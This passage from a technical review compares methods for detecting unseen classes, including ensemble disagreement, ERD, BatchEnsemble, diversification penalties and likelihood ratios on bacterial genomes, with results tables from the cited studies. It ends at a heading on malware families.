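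Some images in these collections also show known objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several popular test sets. They found an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in 20.2% of the clear cases from ImageNet-O and 25.6% of those from Textures, but in only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from iNaturalist. A detector that accepts such an image as known may be right. The networks here knew only 200 of those classes, so fewer images would count as known to them, and the iNaturalist result holds either way. The energy score's lead is less certain to carry over to other tests, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many detection methods did not consistently beat a network's highest probability on a cleaned collection.

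### The original tests of deep ensembles

The 2022 results seem to contradict the work that made ensembles of neural networks popular for this purpose. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained several networks from different random starts and averaged their predictions. They showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, photographs of objects to networks trained on house numbers, and non-dog ImageNet images to networks trained on ImageNet dogs. In all three tests, the ensemble's predictions were more uncertain on unseen classes than on known ones, and in the letter and dog tests this uncertainty grew as more networks were added. The researchers suggested handing low-confidence cases to a human or a simpler model.

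The two studies are compatible. Disagreement used alone failed in the 2022 study, but the 2016 tests measured the entropy and the highest probability of the averaged prediction, which reflect both shared doubt and disagreement. Xia and Bouganis also found that ensemble entropy beat a single network's entropy, by 58.0% to 62.1%.

The digit experiment also gave a hint of the harder problem. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues sorted the letters by how much the networks disagreed, measured as mutual information times the number of networks. The networks agreed most on "I", which looks like a handwritten 1, and disagreed more on letters that look less like digits.

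### Members that share a wrong label

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, measured how much networks agree on unseen classes. They trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and recorded, for each image, the largest share of networks that gave the same label. The images were random noise, computer-generated images, photographs of indoor scenes and, for comparison, ordinary ImageNet test images. Agreement was always higher than random labeling would produce, and it rose as the images became more natural and more like the training data.

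This pattern is a problem for disagreement-based deferral, because the networks agree most on the unseen classes that most resemble known ones. But Hacohen and colleagues show the results as histograms without giving percentages, and their measure does not account for the networks' confidence. The indoor photographs may also contain objects that do have an ImageNet label, which could explain some of the agreement. Bitterwolf and colleagues found such objects in 59.5% of the images they checked from a different collection of scene photographs.

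Networks also share mistakes on known classes. Hacohen and colleagues found that their networks gave test images almost the same labels, even when those labels were wrong. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) distinguishes ensemble errors in which the networks split between several classes from those in which they consistently choose the same wrong class.

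The clearest shared error on an unseen class is mistaking viceroy butterflies for monarchs. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include the monarch but not the viceroy, which looks almost identical except for a black line across its hindwing. Galil and colleagues report that, despite their many different designs, all the models in their study labeled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs.

Even this result does not give the rate of unanimous agreement. Suppose five networks each label 60% of viceroys as monarchs. All five would agree on "monarch" for about 8% of the images if their errors were independent, and for 60% if they erred on exactly the same images. Hacohen's results suggest that errors overlap more than chance would predict, but they do not show how much more for viceroys.

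Galil and colleagues also ranked thousands of unseen classes by how confident each model was on them, then tested each model on groups of increasing difficulty. On the hardest group, detection by highest probability was close to guessing for all 525 models. This shows that average confidence will miss some unseen classes almost entirely, but not that the models would agree with each other on those classes, since each model had its own hardest group.

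Some unseen classes don't resemble any one known class as closely as the viceroy does. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) describes tests of ImageNet models on microscope images and on rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, neither of which is an ImageNet class. The models gave different images of the same concept many unrelated labels. This variation is between images, so the members of an ensemble could still agree on a label for each image.

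### Disagreement in larger models

The networks in the 2022 study are small by current standards, and larger ones may disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation that starts with grouping networks. Take many trained networks, divide them into groups, and treat each group's averaged prediction as one member. As the groups grow, their averages converge on the same prediction, so the mutual information between groups goes to zero. The disagreement is still there, but inside the groups:

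total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

Suppose half of all networks classify an unseen animal as a cat with certainty, and the other half classify it as a dog with certainty. If the ensemble's members are individual networks, mutual information is about 0.69 nats. If each member is instead a large group of networks, every member gives cat and dog a probability of about one half each. Mutual information is then close to zero, because the uncertainty is within each member rather than between members. Ensemble entropy remains 0.69 nats, so an entropy threshold can still detect the uncertainty.

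Kirsch tested 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using images of house numbers as the unseen classes. Going from 24 separate networks to two groups of 12 lowered mutual information on the house numbers and gradually worsened detection. Part of the drop may come from having fewer members to compare, since two members cannot produce more than 0.69 nats of mutual information. But disagreement also fell in a toy regression task where the number of groups stayed at ten and only their size grew.

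More speculatively, Kirsch proposes that a single wide network may already behave like an ensemble, because a wide layer averages over many internal units. Several such networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles and disagree less. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same.

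Detection can improve even when disagreement falls. In the digit experiment, AUROC rose slightly with width, even though the average gap between unseen-class and known-class scores shrank. But a fixed threshold chosen for narrow networks would flag fewer inputs when applied to wide ones. Kirsch cites a 2024 preprint by Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that detection got significantly worse in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

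Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one wide digit classifier by switching off different sets of its weights. These disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. This fits the idea of a hidden ensemble, but Kirsch acknowledges that it does not prove that internal averaging causes the loss of disagreement. The entropy of the extracted ensemble detected clothing less well than the entropy of the original network.

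### Cheap ensembles in 2026

Disagreement can also disappear because the members share most of their parameters. Training and running five full networks is expensive, so engineers often use cheaper substitutes. One is BatchEnsemble, in which all members share a weight matrix *W* and each has two small vectors, *r_i* and *s_i*, that rescale it:

*W_i* = *W* ∘ (*r_i* *s_i*ᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying matching entries. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared four BatchEnsemble members with four independently trained networks. They trained both groups on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers.

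| Method | Mutual information on house numbers (nats) | House numbers accepted as known (FPR@95) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 31.8% |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 0.010 | 29.7% |
| Four independent networks | 0.277 | 19.9% |

The second column is based on the highest averaged probability. BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, and its detection rate differed from a single network's by much less than the margin of error. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members had nearly identical weights and almost always gave the same label, even for images of clothing. Zamyatin and colleagues used a fairly small network and short training, while BatchEnsemble's creators had reported better results with larger networks trained for longer. Those earlier results included no measure of disagreement, so they do not show whether the members differed.

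Another way to avoid training several networks is to train one, freeze everything except its final classifier, and attach several new classifiers, called heads. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, using satellite images and spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. All the heads on a network receive the same features and learn from the same labels, so they tend to make similar predictions.

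Their results show that sharing features can make disagreement worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while confidence works about as well as before. With one of their two network designs, they compared five complete networks with 15 heads spread over three networks, using a different collection of aerial images as the unfamiliar inputs. With highest probability as the score, FPR@95 was similar, at 23.7% for the complete networks and 22.3% for the heads. With mutual information, which measures disagreement, it was 22.4% for the complete networks and 33.8% for the heads. Training the heads to disagree on blurred images lowered their rate to 25.8%.

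Mutual information worked about as well as confidence for the five complete networks, unlike in the 2022 ImageNet study. The same was true of the second network design, at 34.1% against 33.6%. A likely reason is that the satellite task was easier. The ensembles labeled more than 98% of known-class images correctly and seldom disagreed on them, so the threshold could be low enough for modest disagreement to exceed it. The ImageNet ensemble mislabeled 16.3% of known-class images, and disagreement on known classes raised its threshold.

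## Held-out image classes and ensembles trained to disagree

The members of an ordinary ensemble differ only by chance. Țifrea and colleagues instead train the members to disagree on unseen classes. Their method, *ensembles with regularized disagreement* (ERD), is the strongest argument for continuing to use disagreement to detect unseen classes, because it beat distance-based detectors on several sets of held-out image classes. It needs a batch of unlabeled images that already includes the unseen class.

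### One batch, a different label for each member

Their example is a hospital that classifies chest X-rays as patients arrive and saves them up over the week. If a new disease is spreading, some of the week's X-rays will show it, mixed in with known conditions, and nobody will have labeled them. The hospital already has a working classifier and its labeled training images. ERD then takes these steps:

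1. Pick a different known label for each member at random.
2. Give that label to every image in the batch, right or wrong.
3. Start each member as a copy of the existing classifier, and fine-tune it on the correctly labeled training images together with the mislabeled batch.
4. Stop when accuracy on a separate set of known-class images is at its highest.
5. Flag a new input if the average distance between pairs of members' predictions exceeds a threshold.

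Suppose the known classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer, and the batch contains birds and frogs. One member is trained to label every image in the batch "airplane", another "cat" and a third "deer". For the birds, these labels contradict thousands of correctly labeled birds in the training set. The training set has no labeled frogs, so the arbitrary labels for frogs conflict with it much less. Networks tend to learn consistent patterns before they memorize exceptions, so each member learns its label for frogs early and its label for birds late. In between, the members all classify a bird as "bird" but give a frog three different labels.

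Step 4 finds this interval without any labeled frogs. Once the members start to memorize the wrong labels for birds, they also mislabel birds in the validation set, and validation accuracy drops. If training continued, the members would disagree on known classes too, and the human would receive far too many images from those classes.

The procedure is cheap. Two members already work well, and fine-tuning took about five minutes on two graphics processors.

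### What the theorem assumes

Țifrea and colleagues proved that a good stopping time exists in a simplified setting. The network has two layers, with many hidden units, and gradient descent adjusts only the first layer to minimize squared error. The labeled and unlabeled images together must form clusters of similar size that meet three conditions:

- Every point lies within a small distance ε of its cluster's center, and clusters with different labels have centers at least 2ε apart.
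- At most a fraction ρ of the labels in any cluster are wrong, where ρ is at most 1/(4(*C* − 1)) for *C* known classes.
- No unseen-class image falls in a cluster whose label differs from the arbitrary one.

Then, with high probability over the random starting weights, after about ‖*M*‖²/λ steps the network fits the training set and gives the arbitrary label to every unseen-class image in the batch, but still labels the known-class images correctly. Here *M* is the matrix of cluster centers and λ measures how well the network can tell them apart. The proof applies an earlier theorem about training with wrong labels, and it also covers new images close to a cluster's center.

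The experiments don't meet these conditions. With five known classes, ρ can be at most 1/16, or about 6%. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, each known class had about 4,000 labeled images and 500 in the batch, so about 11% of the labels were wrong for every class other than the arbitrary one. The unseen classes were also much smaller than the known ones. The method still worked, so these two conditions are stricter than necessary.

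The separation between clusters matters more. In the two-class example, ordinary members confidently gave the unseen class at (10, 1) the same label. If a batch contained examples of that class, and the members were networks that can draw curved boundaries, one member could learn to label them A and another B, because no known example lies nearby. The class at (2.3, 0.3) lies among genuine examples of B. A member trained to label it A would fail to fit its examples, as it would with mislabeled Bs, so both members would still output B.

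### Results on held-out classes

Țifrea and colleagues created near unseen classes by splitting the classes in each image collection in half. On CIFAR-10, the networks learned airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer, and the unseen classes were dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. On CIFAR-100, they learned 50 classes and the other 50 were unseen. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers, they learned the digits 0 to 4. Half the images in each batch came from unseen classes, and the researchers tested on fresh images in the same proportions. For far unseen classes, they used a different collection.

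Their second metric is the *true-negative rate at 95%* (TNR@95), the share of known-class images that the system accepts when its threshold catches 95% of unseen-class images. Higher is better. TNR@95 measures the human's extra work at a fixed detection rate, whereas FPR@95 measures how many unseen-class images are missed when that extra work is fixed. Each cell below gives AUROC, then TNR@95.

| Known classes, unseen classes | Ordinary ensemble | Mahalanobis, tuned on the unseen classes | Mahalanobis, unlabeled batch only | Batch classifier | ERD |
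|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.84 / 0.48 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SVHN, two halves | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.92 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.63 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.95 / 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, two halves | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.64 / 0.13 | 0.85 / 0.43 | 0.89 / 0.57 |
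| CIFAR-100, two halves | 0.78 / 0.35 | 0.72 / 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.81 / 0.41 |

Mahalanobis distance beat the ordinary ensemble on all three far collections but lost to it on the held-out halves of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A house number looks nothing like an animal or a vehicle, so its features lie far from every known class, while a truck's features may lie close to an automobile's. The Gram method, another detector, flags unusual combinations of features in several layers of a network. It did better than Mahalanobis distance on house numbers (1.00/0.98 with CIFAR-10 as the known classes) but worse on the held-out half of CIFAR-10 (0.67/0.15).

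The standard Mahalanobis detector scores an image by combining distances from several layers. The researchers tuned this combination on examples of the unseen classes, which also gave the detector an advantage that no deployed system would have. When they tuned it on the unlabeled batch instead, its AUROC on the CIFAR-10 halves fell from 0.79 to 0.64.

Two competing methods that use the batch also had privileged information. nnPU was given the true share of unseen-class images in the batch. It narrowly beat ERD on the SVHN halves, at 0.96/0.73, but scored only 0.61/0.11 on the CIFAR-10 halves. MCD, an earlier method that trains two classifiers to disagree on the batch, was tuned on the unseen classes. It still scored only 0.69/0.25 on the CIFAR-10 halves, because its two classifiers did not disagree enough.

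ERD had a batch of unseen-class images to learn from, which the ordinary ensemble did not, but this doesn't explain all of its improvement. The batch classifier in the table is a single network trained to tell the labeled training set from the unlabeled batch, with early stopping but no disagreement. On the CIFAR-10 halves it reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.89 for ERD. On the other two pairs of halves it did worse than the ordinary ensemble, while ERD did better.

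Even ERD creates a lot of work for the human. To catch 95% of the images from unseen classes, it would have to refer 43% of known-class images on CIFAR-10 and 59% on CIFAR-100. An ordinary ensemble would refer 61% and 65%, and the tuned Mahalanobis detector 73% and 80%.

The score matters as well as the training. The ordinary ensembles in the table use the entropy of the averaged prediction, and switching them to pairwise disagreement only changed their average AUROC over the six tests from 0.87 to 0.86. For ERD ensembles with five members, pairwise disagreement averaged 0.94 and entropy only 0.77. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and house numbers as the unseen ones, entropy scored 0.36, worse than guessing, while disagreement scored 1.00. Entropy probably did worse because five members that each put all their probability on a different label produce an entropy of 1.61 nats, and a known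 CIFAR-100 image can exceed this when the members spread their probability over many of the hundred labels.

Better features can matter more than either kind of score. Țifrea and colleagues also tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger photograph collection. The transformer scored 0.97/0.83 on the CIFAR-10 halves, better than a five-member ERD ensemble (0.93/0.70). However, ImageNet-21k includes the CIFAR classes, so the transformer had already been trained on the classes that count as unseen here. On the SVHN halves, it scored 0.89/0.68, below ERD's 0.95/0.74.

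The satellite experiments of Anumasa and colleagues show the same dependence on features. With one network design, Mahalanobis distance in a single network accepted 23.0% of the unfamiliar images as known (FPR@95), about the same as five complete networks scored by highest probability (23.7%). With the other design, the distance score accepted 65.5% and the five networks accepted 33.6%.

### Chest X-rays of new diseases

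The hospital example is also the hardest test of ERD. Țifrea and colleagues ran it on a medical benchmark of chest X-rays and retinal photographs, where its average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. But that average combines three tasks: detecting images from another domain, corrupted images and diseases absent from training. Only the last involves unseen classes in the sense used here, and every method did much worse on it.

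The benchmark contains two X-ray collections, NIH and PC. With five-member ensembles, ERD scored 0.99/0.99 on the second PC task, which uses altered images. On new diseases, it scored 0.77/0.17 in the PC collection and 0.46/0.04 in the NIH collection. An AUROC of 0.46 is slightly worse than guessing. The 0.04 means that to catch 95% of the new diseases in the NIH collection, a hospital would also have to send a doctor 96% of the X-rays of known conditions.

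The test conditions were also favorable, since half of each batch showed new diseases and the researchers tested on the same images they had used for fine-tuning. The pretrained transformer did little better than chance on new diseases in both collections, with an AUROC of 0.54 on each. ERD still had the best average on the new-disease tasks, but this is better evidence that the tasks are hard than that a hospital could rely on ERD.

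The training curves suggest that this happens because, when unseen classes resemble known ones, training on the correctly labeled images leads the members to agree on a known label for the unseen images. On the CIFAR-10 halves, the members therefore took longer to learn their arbitrary labels for the unseen classes. Validation accuracy began to fall around the eighth pass through the data, before they had finished learning those labels, so the stopping rule ended training while the members still agreed on some unseen-class images. A new lung disease may differ from a known one in only a few image details, which would lengthen this delay.

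### The first encounter

ERD cannot protect the first patient with a new disease, because that patient's X-ray goes to a classifier trained before the disease appeared, and the hospital fine-tunes the ensemble only at the end of the week. Even then, one X-ray might not be enough. Țifrea and colleagues state that the batch needs at least a few examples from the unseen class. They recommend ERD for offline use, not for real-time detection or rare, isolated anomalies.

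ERD can still find the mistake afterward, because it works about as well on the images in its own batch as on fresh ones. The hospital could then recall the patients whose X-rays ERD flags. This helps only if the decision can be reversed, as a diagnosis often can.

The batch does not have to be large. With 500 known-class and 500 unseen-class images, ERD scored 0.87/0.50 on the CIFAR-10 halves and 0.79/0.38 on the CIFAR-100 halves. It also kept working on corrupted unseen-class test images. But these images came from classes already in the batch, so the test does not show how the ensemble would respond to another unseen class.

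*Diversify and Conquer* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier from very few labeled images and, again, a large unlabeled collection that includes unseen classes. It attaches ten classification heads to one shared network and trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabeled images. The labeled examples make the heads agree on known classes but not on unseen ones, so if the heads disagree about an image, it probably belongs to an unseen class.

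Kong and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over the known classes plus a single "unknown" class. With ten labeled images for each of 50 CIFAR-100 classes, the heads alone reached 41.5%, and training them to differ raised this to 54.9%. Further changes, which taught the shared network about the suspected outliers and reduced their weight in training, raised it to 63.3%, compared with 56.6% for the best competing method. On CIFAR-10, a competing method called IOMatch was more accurate at every number of labels, with 79.0% against 75.1% at 25 labels per class. Kong and colleagues attribute this to having tuned their settings on CIFAR-100.

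A system can also use such a batch without training an ensemble to disagree. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method that first separates likely outliers from the unlabeled images and then trains a detector on them, with proven bounds on the errors of both steps. This method also learns about unseen classes from unlabeled data, so it has the same problem when it first encounters a class.

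### Disagreement without examples of the unseen class

Other methods try to create disagreement among the members before any unseen class appears. They can train the members only on known-class images, or on altered versions of them, so the disagreement may not carry over to unseen classes.

In *Novel Ensemble Diversification Methods for Open-Set Scenarios*, Farber, Goldenberg and colleagues (2022) train each ensemble member to predict the correct label for known images, but penalize correlation between the members' probabilities for the wrong labels. Every member should label a horse "horse", but one might rank "deer" second and another "dog". If an unseen animal resembles a horse, the members may then give it different labels.

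They tested this with pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first network gave one particular label to some images from outside the ten classes. The second network gave the same label to 37.8% of those images after ordinary training and to 25.1% after training for disagreement, compared with the 10% expected from choosing among the ten labels at random. In a test with equal numbers of known-class and unseen-class images, the share that an ensemble correctly labeled or rejected rose from 71.2% to 78.4% for the largest network. In a separate test on known classes alone, a disagreement penalty of the same strength lowered accuracy only from 95.5% to 95.1%.

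Farber and colleagues also tried training each new member to ignore the features that earlier members had learned. This worked best for recognizing people, but their first method usually did better on object classes.

Ensemble members can also be trained so that different classes lie next to each other in each member's features. *PredIN* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this for hand gestures recorded as electrical signals from muscles. It trains two members together, and each learns a central point for every known gesture. If two gestures are neighbors in one member, training pushes them apart in the other. An unseen gesture that lands near one known gesture in the first member may then land near a different one in the second, which would lower its average similarity to any single gesture.

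On four gesture datasets, PredIN's AUROC was between 75.7% and 82.2%, only 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points higher than an ordinary two-member ensemble's. Some of this gain came from a separate change that spreads the known classes apart within each member. Without it, training for disagreement did worse than the ordinary ensemble on two of the four datasets. On photographs, PredIN reached 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and 77.2% on a small version of ImageNet, slightly ahead of the best competing method's 90.3% and 76.8%. But Liu and colleagues did not include an ordinary ensemble in the photograph comparison, so it does not show how much the added disagreement contributed.

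At the scale of ImageNet, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, train members to disagree on difficult training images. For each image, they take the label that one member considers most likely, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that this member and another give it. They add the following penalty, with more weight on images that the ensemble gets wrong:

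penalty = −log(*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*))

The penalty is near zero when one member is sure the label is right and the other is sure it is wrong, and very large when both are sure it is right. To save computation, the researchers apply the penalty to one random pair of members at a time and train only the last two layers of a large pretrained network.

In an ordinary ensemble of five, whose members also shared all but the last two layers, the members gave an average of 1.05 different labels to an image from a known class and 1.23 to an image from OpenImages, a collection of unseen classes, so they usually agreed on unseen classes too. After training for disagreement, the averages were 1.36 and 4.11.

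To detect unseen classes, Rubinstein and colleagues take the highest probability that any member gives each label and add these up over all labels. If every member is certain, the sum equals the number of different labels they chose. This score reached an AUROC of 0.977 on iNaturalist plants and 0.941 on OpenImages. An ordinary ensemble with varied training settings, scored by its highest averaged probability, reached 0.969 and 0.923, and a single network, scored by its highest probability, reached 0.958 and 0.909. The lead over the ordinary ensemble is modest, and averaged energy matched the new score on iNaturalist. The network was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which may have included some of the supposedly unseen plants and objects.

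Accuracy on known classes fell from 85.4% for a single network to 82.9%, although an appendix gives 85.3% for the method. At a setting chosen to detect corrupted images, the ensemble's members disagreed on nearly every image, and the ensemble labeled only 1% of known-class images correctly. The appendix also reports, without explanation, that mutual information scored only 0.586 on iNaturalist and 0.576 on OpenImages. These scores are hard to reconcile with the label counts, since members that confidently assign four different labels should have high mutual information.

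*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) trains ensemble members to rely on different parts of an image and reports better detection with and without example outliers. The blurred training images in Anumasa and colleagues (2026) serve the same purpose. They chose blur because it made independently trained networks disagree, raising mutual information from 0.023 nats on clean images to as much as 0.288 on blurred ones.

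The tests also included two sets of satellite images from around the world. The near set contains types of land that overlap in meaning with the known classes, and the far set contains types with no direct counterpart among them. The table gives FPR@95 with mutual information as the score.

| Ensemble | Near, Spikformer | Far, Spikformer | Near, ResNet19 | Far, ResNet19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five complete networks | 35.2% | 40.3% | 31.2% | 19.8% |
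| 15 heads, ordinary training | 40.3% | 44.6% | 36.0% | 23.1% |
| 15 heads, trained to disagree | 36.9% | 30.7% | 39.5% | 21.7% |

Training the heads to disagree helped most on the far set with the Spikformer design, cutting the error rate by about 14 points. On the near set, it lowered the error rate by about three points with one design and raised it slightly with the other, but both changes are within the variation between runs. Because the near set overlaps with the known classes, some images counted as errors may show land that the system could reasonably recognize.

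## Bacteria and malware families discovered after training

Researchers usually create unseen classes by holding out some of the classes they already have. In genomics and computer security, new classes appear naturally as biologists sequence new bacteria and attackers write new malware. Splitting the data by date gives a more realistic test, since nobody could have labeled the later classes before the training cutoff.

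Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built such a test from 11,672 bacterial genomes in a public database. They used the genus as the class and dated each genus by its earliest genome. The ten known classes, including *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Mycobacterium*, date from before 2011. The researchers used 60 genera that first appeared between 2011 and 2016 for tuning, and 60 that first appeared after 2016 for the final test. The known-class test data also came from genomes released after 2016. The researchers cut every genome into fragments of 250 letters (A, C, G or T), a common read length for sequencing machines.

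Most inputs to a bacteria classifier may belong to unseen classes. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences come from unknown bacteria. At that rate, a system that deferred every such sequence would send most of its inputs to humans, so a detector would mainly keep false identifications out of the results.

### Why raw likelihood misleads

One kind of novelty detector ignores the labels and learns how probable each input is. Ren and colleagues trained a network to predict each letter of a fragment from the letters before it. Adding up the logarithms of these predictions gives the fragment's log-likelihood:

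log p(*x*) = Σ_d log p(*x_d* | *x*₁, …, *x*_{d−1})

The likelihoods of fragments from known and unseen genera overlapped heavily, with an AUROC of only 0.626, even though fragments from unseen genera should be harder to predict and so have lower likelihoods. The researchers traced the problem to *GC-content*, the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. GC-content strongly affected the likelihood, so a fragment from an unseen genus could score higher than one from a known genus without containing any of the patterns typical of known bacteria.

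A network trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, with an AUROC of 0.089, far worse than guessing. The likelihood mostly reflected how many black background pixels an image had, because those pixels are easy to predict.

To correct for this, Ren and colleagues treat each input as two independent parts, a background *x_B* with general statistics such as GC-content, and a part *x_S* with patterns specific to the known classes:

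p(*x*) = p(*x_B*) p(*x_S*)

Only the second factor helps to detect unseen classes, but nobody can mark which letters belong to which part. The researchers therefore train a second network, the background model, on the same fragments after replacing some letters at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. The replacements disrupt the specific patterns and leave the general statistics largely intact. If θ is the original model and θ₀ the background model, the score is the log of their likelihood ratio:

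LLR(*x*) = log [p_θ(*x*) / p_θ₀(*x*)] = log [p_θ(*x_B*) / p_θ₀(*x_B*)] + log [p_θ(*x_S*) / p_θ₀(*x_S*)]

If both models predict the background equally well, the first term is close to zero and only the second remains. That term is large when the input contains patterns that the original model learned and the background model did not. A low ratio therefore suggests an unseen class.

In an invented example, a known-class fragment has a log-likelihood of −300 for its background and −40 for its specific patterns, for a total of −340. An unseen-class fragment has an easier background, at −270, but unfamiliar patterns, at −60, for a total of −330. Raw likelihood therefore ranks the unseen-class fragment as more familiar. If the background model gives both backgrounds the same scores and both sets of patterns −60, its totals are −360 and −330. Subtracting these from the original totals gives log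 ratios of 20 and 0, which correctly rank the known-class fragment as more familiar.

The method has two settings, the share of letters replaced and a penalty on large weights in the background model. The researchers chose them using the genera from 2011 to 2016. They chose the same settings when they used known-class fragments with 10% of the letters changed as stand-ins for new bacteria, so the method doesn't need real examples of other unseen classes.

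### Ratio and ensemble on 60 new genera

The comparison included single classifiers, ensembles and distance in a classifier's features.

| Score | AUROC on new genera |
|---|---|
| Likelihood, one model | 0.626 |
| Likelihood, five models, average minus variance | 0.628 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.755 |
| Highest probability, one classifier | 0.634 |
| Averaged prediction, 5 classifiers | 0.682 |
| Averaged prediction, 10 classifiers | 0.690 |
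| Averaged prediction, 20 classifiers | 0.695 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.525 |

Going from one classifier to five raised the AUROC by 0.048, and the next 15 added only 0.013. These ensembles used the averaged prediction, so the results don't show how well disagreement alone would have worked. The second row comes closer to testing disagreement, because its score falls when the five likelihood models differ. That score was practically no better than one model's, perhaps because GC-content skewed all five in the same way.

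Mahalanobis distance, which had done well on image classes far from the known ones, was barely better than guessing. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because the new genera are interleaved with the known ones on the bacterial family tree. The likelihood ratio's lead over ensembles also does not hold for every kind of data. With clothing as the known classes and digits as the unseen ones, the ratio scored 0.994 and a 20-member ensemble scored 0.857. With small photographs as the known classes and house numbers as the unseen ones, the ensemble was slightly ahead, at 0.946 against 0.930.

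The averages also hide large differences between genera. The ratio did better on 42 of the 60 and the ensemble on 18.

| Unseen genus | Genetic distance to nearest known class | Likelihood ratio (AUROC) | 20-member ensemble (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blautia* | 0.320 | 0.708 | 0.828 |
| *Natronolimnobius* | 0.273 | 0.857 | 0.585 |
| *Planctomyces* | 0.252 | 0.804 | 0.568 |
| *Plesiomonas* | 0.172 | 0.646 | 0.814 |
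| *Dietzia* | 0.147 | 0.796 | 0.306 |
| *Tatumella* | 0.141 | 0.660 | 0.828 |
| *Lelliottia* | 0.095 | 0.535 | 0.866 |

The ensemble scored below 0.5 on five genera, so it was typically more confident about their fragments than about fragments from classes it was trained on. *Dietzia* was the worst case. The ratio did better than guessing on all five.

Taxonomy may explain this. Eleven of the 60 genera, including *Dietzia*, are actinobacteria, a large group that has only one member among the known classes, *Mycobacterium*. On these eleven, the ensemble's AUROC averages 0.50, no better than guessing, while the ratio's averages 0.72. The ensemble's members may be confidently labeling many of these fragments *Mycobacterium*, but Ren and colleagues report only detection scores, not labels.

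*Lelliottia*, *Plesiomonas* and *Tatumella* show the opposite result. They belong to the same order as three known classes, *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Yersinia*. A fragment that could come from any of the three would leave the ensemble members unsure or split between labels, and either would lower the averaged confidence. It would also contain many patterns that the likelihood model had learned from those classes, so its likelihood ratio would look normal. If this is right, an ensemble has more trouble with an unseen class that resembles one known class than with one that resembles several.

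Genetic distance predicts the ratio's success much better than the ensemble's. Ren and colleagues measured this distance by comparing how often short strings of letters occur in two genomes. Across the 60 genera, its correlation with AUROC was 0.570 for the ratio and 0.277 for the ensemble. Squaring these figures shows that distance accounts for about 32% of the variation in AUROC for the ratio and 8% for the ensemble. A biologist who knew that a new genus was only distantly related to the known ones could therefore conclude little about whether the ensemble would detect it. The ensemble did little better than guessing on *Natronolimnobius* and *Planctomyces*, which are both among the more distant genera.

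Combining the two scores might catch more than either alone, since they fail on different genera, but Ren and colleagues did not test this.

### Pretraining on unlabeled DNA

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) later improved detection by changing the features. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they first trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to fill in hidden letters in unlabeled DNA. They then fine-tuned it to classify the ten known genera and tested it on the same 60 new ones.

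| Network | Accuracy on known classes | Mahalanobis distance (AUROC) | Highest probability (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no pretraining | 85.9% | 0.648 | 0.658 |
| Pretrained transformer | 89.8% | 0.775 | 0.735 |

With either score, the single pretrained network did better than the 2019 ensemble of 20. To fill in missing letters, a network has to learn patterns it would not need just to tell ten genera apart, and some of these may distinguish new bacteria. Details of training matter too, since the older type of network reached 0.648 with Mahalanobis distance here, compared with 0.525 in the 2019 results.

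The pretraining data included the unlabeled tuning set, which contains sequences from genera discovered between 2011 and 2016. The transformer may therefore have learned from some bacteria outside the ten known classes, though not from the 60 test genera. A laboratory could also pretrain on unlabeled DNA, which is plentiful.

Fort and colleagues then added labeled examples from the test genera, so those genera were no longer unseen. Ten examples per genus raised the AUROC to about 0.86, and the best result was 0.885.

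### Transcend: testing the fit to each malware family

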